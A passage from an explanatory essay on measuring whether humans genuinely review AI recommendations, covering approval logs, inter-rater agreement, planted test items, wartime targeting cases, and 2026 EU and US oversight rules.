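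A compulsory viewing time makes this measure worse. If the "approve" button stays grey for ten seconds, every entry in the log shows at least ten seconds, even when the reviewer didn't read the request. The auditor loses the very fast approvals, which were the clearest warning sign. Measuring how soon approvals arrive after the button becomes active can partly replace them. Someone who reads should take longer over a difficult request than an easy one, so if most approvals arrive within a second of that moment, however long or complicated the request, reviewers are probably just waiting.

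A log can also record which material a reviewer opened, which is useful when the decisive evidence isn't in the prompt, as with a file that a command runs or a satellite image of a target. A reviewer who never opened the file decided without it. But opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it, and reviewers who know that the auditor counts openings can open everything without reading it. The material can also be wrong. An officer who looked up the old database entry for the school in Minab would have satisfied a rule that required opening the record, but would have found only the same mistake.

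Tracking refusals by position in a session comes closer to measuring approval fatigue, which should make refusals fall as requests accumulate. However, refusals should also fall if an agent does its riskiest work first, even if the reviewer stays alert. The comparison is also unreliable when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a batch of 10,000 requests contains ten harmful ones, placed at random, and the reviewer catches them all. About a third of the time, one half of the batch will contain at least seven of the ten. If that is the first half, an auditor could easily mistake the drop in refusals for fatigue. A reviewer can also appear steady by refusing a harmless request every so often.

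An independent second reviewer gives the auditor a way to see whether two people object to the same requests. Simple agreement is almost as uninformative as the approval rate, because two reviewers who approve everything agree 100 percent of the time. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

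Suppose two reviewers each refuse ten of the 10,000 requests, and five of those refusals are the same. They agree on 99.9 percent of the requests. But two people who each refused ten at random would agree on about 99.8 percent, so kappa is only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If both approve everything, the formula divides zero by zero, so the auditor can at least see that there is nothing to compare.

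Even perfect agreement between two reviewers (a kappa of 1) doesn't prove that they were right, since two people with the same outdated record will make the same mistake. The second reviewer needs different evidence and shouldn't see the first one's answer before deciding.

Second reviews are expensive, so an auditor may pay for only a sample. If the first reviewer approved all ten harmful requests in a set of 10,000, and the auditor has a random 500 of the set checked, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of the ten. The reviewer would then pass the audit without having caught any of the harmful requests.

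### Fake guns in real suitcases

Real threats are rare, so airports test screeners with fake ones. The software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who raises the alarm sees a message that the threat was a test, and one who lets the bag through sees a message that they missed it. The system also records alarms on bags with no planted image, so it collects evidence of false alarms as well as misses.

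A similar test for confirmation prompts would work like this:

1. An auditor writes a request that is wrong for a reason the reviewer could discover.
2. Software inserts it at a random point in the reviewer's normal work, in the usual box.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses it.
4. The software stops the action either way, records the answer and tells the reviewer that it was a test.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used this method with one item per person, which is enough to estimate how well a group does but gives almost no information about how well any individual does.

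Planted items measure detection directly. They are hard to pass without judgement as long as the auditor also counts false refusals, since a reviewer could otherwise score 100 percent by refusing everything. Planted items also give reviewers feedback they rarely get from their work, because someone who approves a harmful request may never learn that it was harmful.

The result is only as reliable as the test items. The psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined airport screeners' results in 2005 and recommended a large library of images that represents the items screeners are supposed to find. Players of the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items, but a test that used only common kinds would have made them look excellent. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes by a detail such as an odd file name, and catch every one while missing real dangers.

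A planted image also tests only one part of airport security: whether the screener recognises a threat on a screen. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover US investigators had got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts also tested body scanners and physical searches.

### How many test items are enough?

If a reviewer faces n planted items and has a true detection rate of p, the 95 percent margin of error on the measured rate is approximately

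1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 items and a true catch rate of 50 percent, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The auditor could easily measure anything from 36 to 64 percent, and so could not reliably distinguish a reviewer who catches 45 percent of harmful requests from one who catches 55 percent.

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The table shows how long this would take for the developer in the opening example, who sees about forty prompts a day, if one prompt in every hundred is a test:

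| Planted items | Margin of error | Prompts needed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points | 5,000 | 125 |
| 200 | 7 points | 20,000 | 500 |
| 400 | 5 points | 40,000 | 1,000 |

A developer's habits could change completely in 1,000 working days, so an auditor could combine the results of a team instead. Twenty developers would see 40,000 prompts between them in 50 days, but the result would describe the team, and the average could be good even if one member were careless. The formula also assumes that each answer is independent, so if all twenty developers see the same few test items, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

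Detecting a decline is harder than measuring an average. If the auditor splits 50 items evenly between early and late prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points, so a reviewer whose detection rate appeared to fall from 60 to 40 percent might not have changed. Even a reviewer who caught all 50 could have a true miss rate of nearly 6 percent.

Planting tests also changes what the auditor is measuring. Adding 100 of them to 10,000 requests that include 10 harmful ones raises the share of requests that reviewers should reject from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. People search harder when targets are more common, so the score may overstate how well reviewers will do once the tests stop. If the tests are permanent, they help keep reviewers attentive. But the benefit may be small, since the radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested in this way still missed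 30 percent of the cancers.

### False targets in a live war

In that example, more than 90 percent of the wrong requests are tests, and reviewers would soon learn this. That hardly matters for a developer, who should refuse a suspicious command whether or not it is real. But a Patriot crew that had met nine fake missiles for every real one might hesitate when a real one came, and the delay could be fatal.

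Planting false targets in the approval of strikes is more dangerous, because the software has to stop every false strike that an officer approves. Suppose a military plants 1,000 false targets, officers approve half, and the software fails to stop one approved strike in 1,000. The test, which is meant to prevent wrongful strikes, would cause an average of 0.5 wrongful strikes. A false target could also remain in a database after the test, and the Minab case shows that a wrong entry can last a long time. Even a test that works perfectly takes an officer's time away from real targets.

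Exercises avoid these risks if the equipment has no connection to weapons. The auditor could alter some files from past operations by moving a building, replacing a recent image with an old one, or attaching the wrong person's phone records, then give an officer the full set to review. The share of wrong targets should stay low. If one in ten is wrong, the rate that officers believed applied to Lavender, the auditor needs 500 files to include 50 wrong ones. Reviewing them all would take an officer under three hours at 20 seconds a file and 83 hours at ten minutes a file. The exercise would also show how much detection improves with more time, which nobody has measured for real strikes.

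Because people know they are in an exercise, they may be more careful than they would be in the third week of a war. Their score is best read as an upper limit on their performance under real conditions. A low score would still be informative, as it was when Patriot crews shot down too many friendly aircraft in the Army's tests of its new software.

An auditor can supplement exercises by having a second officer re-examine past strikes, which endangers nobody. The second officer sees the evidence available at the time but not the first decision. To find errors in that evidence, the officer also needs newer or independent evidence, such as a later image.

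### Europe's rule against token approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system.

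These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. A company could comply by supplying good instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, while its overseer still approved everything. Knowing about automation bias is a weak defence against habituation, which happens without awareness. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An auditor can check these more easily than attention.

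For systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. An auditor could check that two people confirmed the match, but not whether either of them compared the faces.

Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone that to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European equivalent of Lavender or Maven. An ordinary coding agent usually isn't classed as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it either.

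Europe's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result. The guidelines require oversight that is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

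Courts have taken a similar approach. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had removed several drivers from its platform by automated decision, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, even though they formally decide whether to grant the loan.

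Of these rules, this one comes closest to distinguishing a decision from a reflex, because it depends on whether the person could and did influence the outcome. It doesn't define how much influence is enough. An auditor might count how often reviewers disagree with the software, but a careful reviewer will rarely disagree if the software is nearly always right. Planting wrong recommendations to see whether reviewers catch them would give better evidence, provided nobody's real job or loan depended on the answer.

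### How much human judgment is "appropriate"?

American weapons policy uses a vaguer phrase. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

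American officials have defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since different weapons and situations call for different kinds of judgment. That is reasonable, because a crew with seconds to stop a missile can't examine evidence the way an officer planning next week's strike can. But flexibility also makes a breach hard to prove. If a commander believes that 20 seconds per target is appropriate, an auditor can't dispute that based on the word alone.

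The directive also focuses on weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets that people then strike with other systems. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to AI that supports or recommends decisions about using force, including software for developing targets and choosing weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He doubts that anyone can easily follow how such software reaches its recommendations. A traditional planning group, he says, has built-in checks because its members have different expertise.

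Witnesses raised a similar concern on 16 September 2026 at a hearing organised by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body within the House of Representatives. They warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and Steven Feldstein, who has argued that there was very little time to review targets in Iran. The hearing record also includes +972 Magazine's original report on Lavender, according to the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

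### What the 2026 bills would add

By then, members of both houses had introduced bills that would go beyond the directive. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Senator Adam Schiff followed four days later with the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. In July, a Republican and two Democrats in the House proposed the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026). Each contains something that an auditor could check, but people could also comply with each one without thinking much about a particular target:

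| Bill | What an auditor could check | How someone could comply by reflex |
|---|---|---|
| House bill | Whether someone verified each target with a second source | Compare the target with an outdated record |
| Kelly | Whether operators pass regular tests of identifying targets manually | Pass in training, then approve everything in combat |
| Schiff | Whether a named commander is accountable and reviewed any target outside the original authorisation | Sign a summary that someone else prepared |

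The House proposal is the most concrete. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes it as requiring commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill's wording is looser, calling for a secondary source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", so a report that software wrote and a person lightly edited might qualify.

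The old database entry for the Minab school would probably have qualified too, because people made the mistake in it. The bill requires the second source to have a different origin, but in this case the source needed to be newer. A rule requiring recent evidence, such as an image from the past month for any fixed target, would have been just as easy to audit and more likely to reveal the school.

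The House bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses. Because of the "or", oversight alone would be enough, and that could mean approval by exception, under which an inattentive person would let every strike go ahead. Missile-defence systems are exempt, so the bill would not have covered the Patriot crews of 2003.

Kelly's bill has the best provisions for measuring human sign-off. The Pentagon's testing office would have to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The military would also keep records of how each target was selected and what the operators did. A central repository would collect cases in which a system chose a target the commander didn't intend, even if nobody fired.

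Those last cases are valuable because they include errors that people caught. If the repository held 40 wrong selections and people had stopped 30 of them, the detection rate would be 75 percent. That figure would be too high, because unnoticed errors go unreported, but militaries don't publish any such figure now. However, the bill weakens some of its requirements, including the one to keep records, which applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

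Schiff's bill would make the highest-ranking officer with command over a system accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements". That would settle who is responsible, but a senior commander may be far from the screen, and accepting responsibility for a whole class in advance looks much like blanket approval. The bill would also require the system to give operators timely information on the quality and sufficiency of its data. At Minab, commanders reportedly had such warnings and bypassed them, so an auditor would need to check how people responded to the warnings as well as whether the system displayed them.

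### An unfinished bill and a postponed treaty

The annual defence bill is the most likely way for any of this to become law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft for fiscal year 2027. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Kelly with the measure, while the Arms Control Association reports that most of the text follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts from Kelly's bill. The draft would require systems that people can supervise and stop, records of how those systems selected targets, and a repository of incidents.

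The draft would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This would turn the directive's phrase into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change it alone. But the phrase has no clear definition, and enacting it would not make it easier to test. Much would depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose funding the department's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

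Congress had not settled the final text by late October. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In both chambers, Democrats objected mainly to the war in Iran. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI.

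International rules are further away. In November 2026, countries met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules for weapons that can kill without human control. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's report of the same title (2026) adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

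### A standard that an approver could fail

The House bill and the EU's two-person rule for identifying people are the easiest of these texts to audit, but compliance with them shows only that someone completed a step. The European data-protection guidelines come closest to the right standard, which is whether a person influenced the decision, but they don't say how to measure that. Kelly's bill would require benchmarks for people and machines working together, but would let the Pentagon choose them. None of the texts sets a minimum detection rate.

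A testable standard for planned strikes could be short. For example, it could require a unit's officers to refuse at least 80 percent of the wrong targets and no more than 5 percent of the correct ones in realistic exercises run at wartime pace. With 400 wrong targets spread across the unit, the margin of error at 80 percent would be about four points, so an auditor could distinguish a unit that clearly met the standard from one that fell well short.

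The two thresholds are policy choices and would have to differ between jobs. For officers who approve strikes on buildings, a false refusal usually means a delay, so commanders could tolerate many false refusals to prevent one more strike on a school. A missile-defence crew could tolerate far fewer, because a false refusal may be fatal to them.
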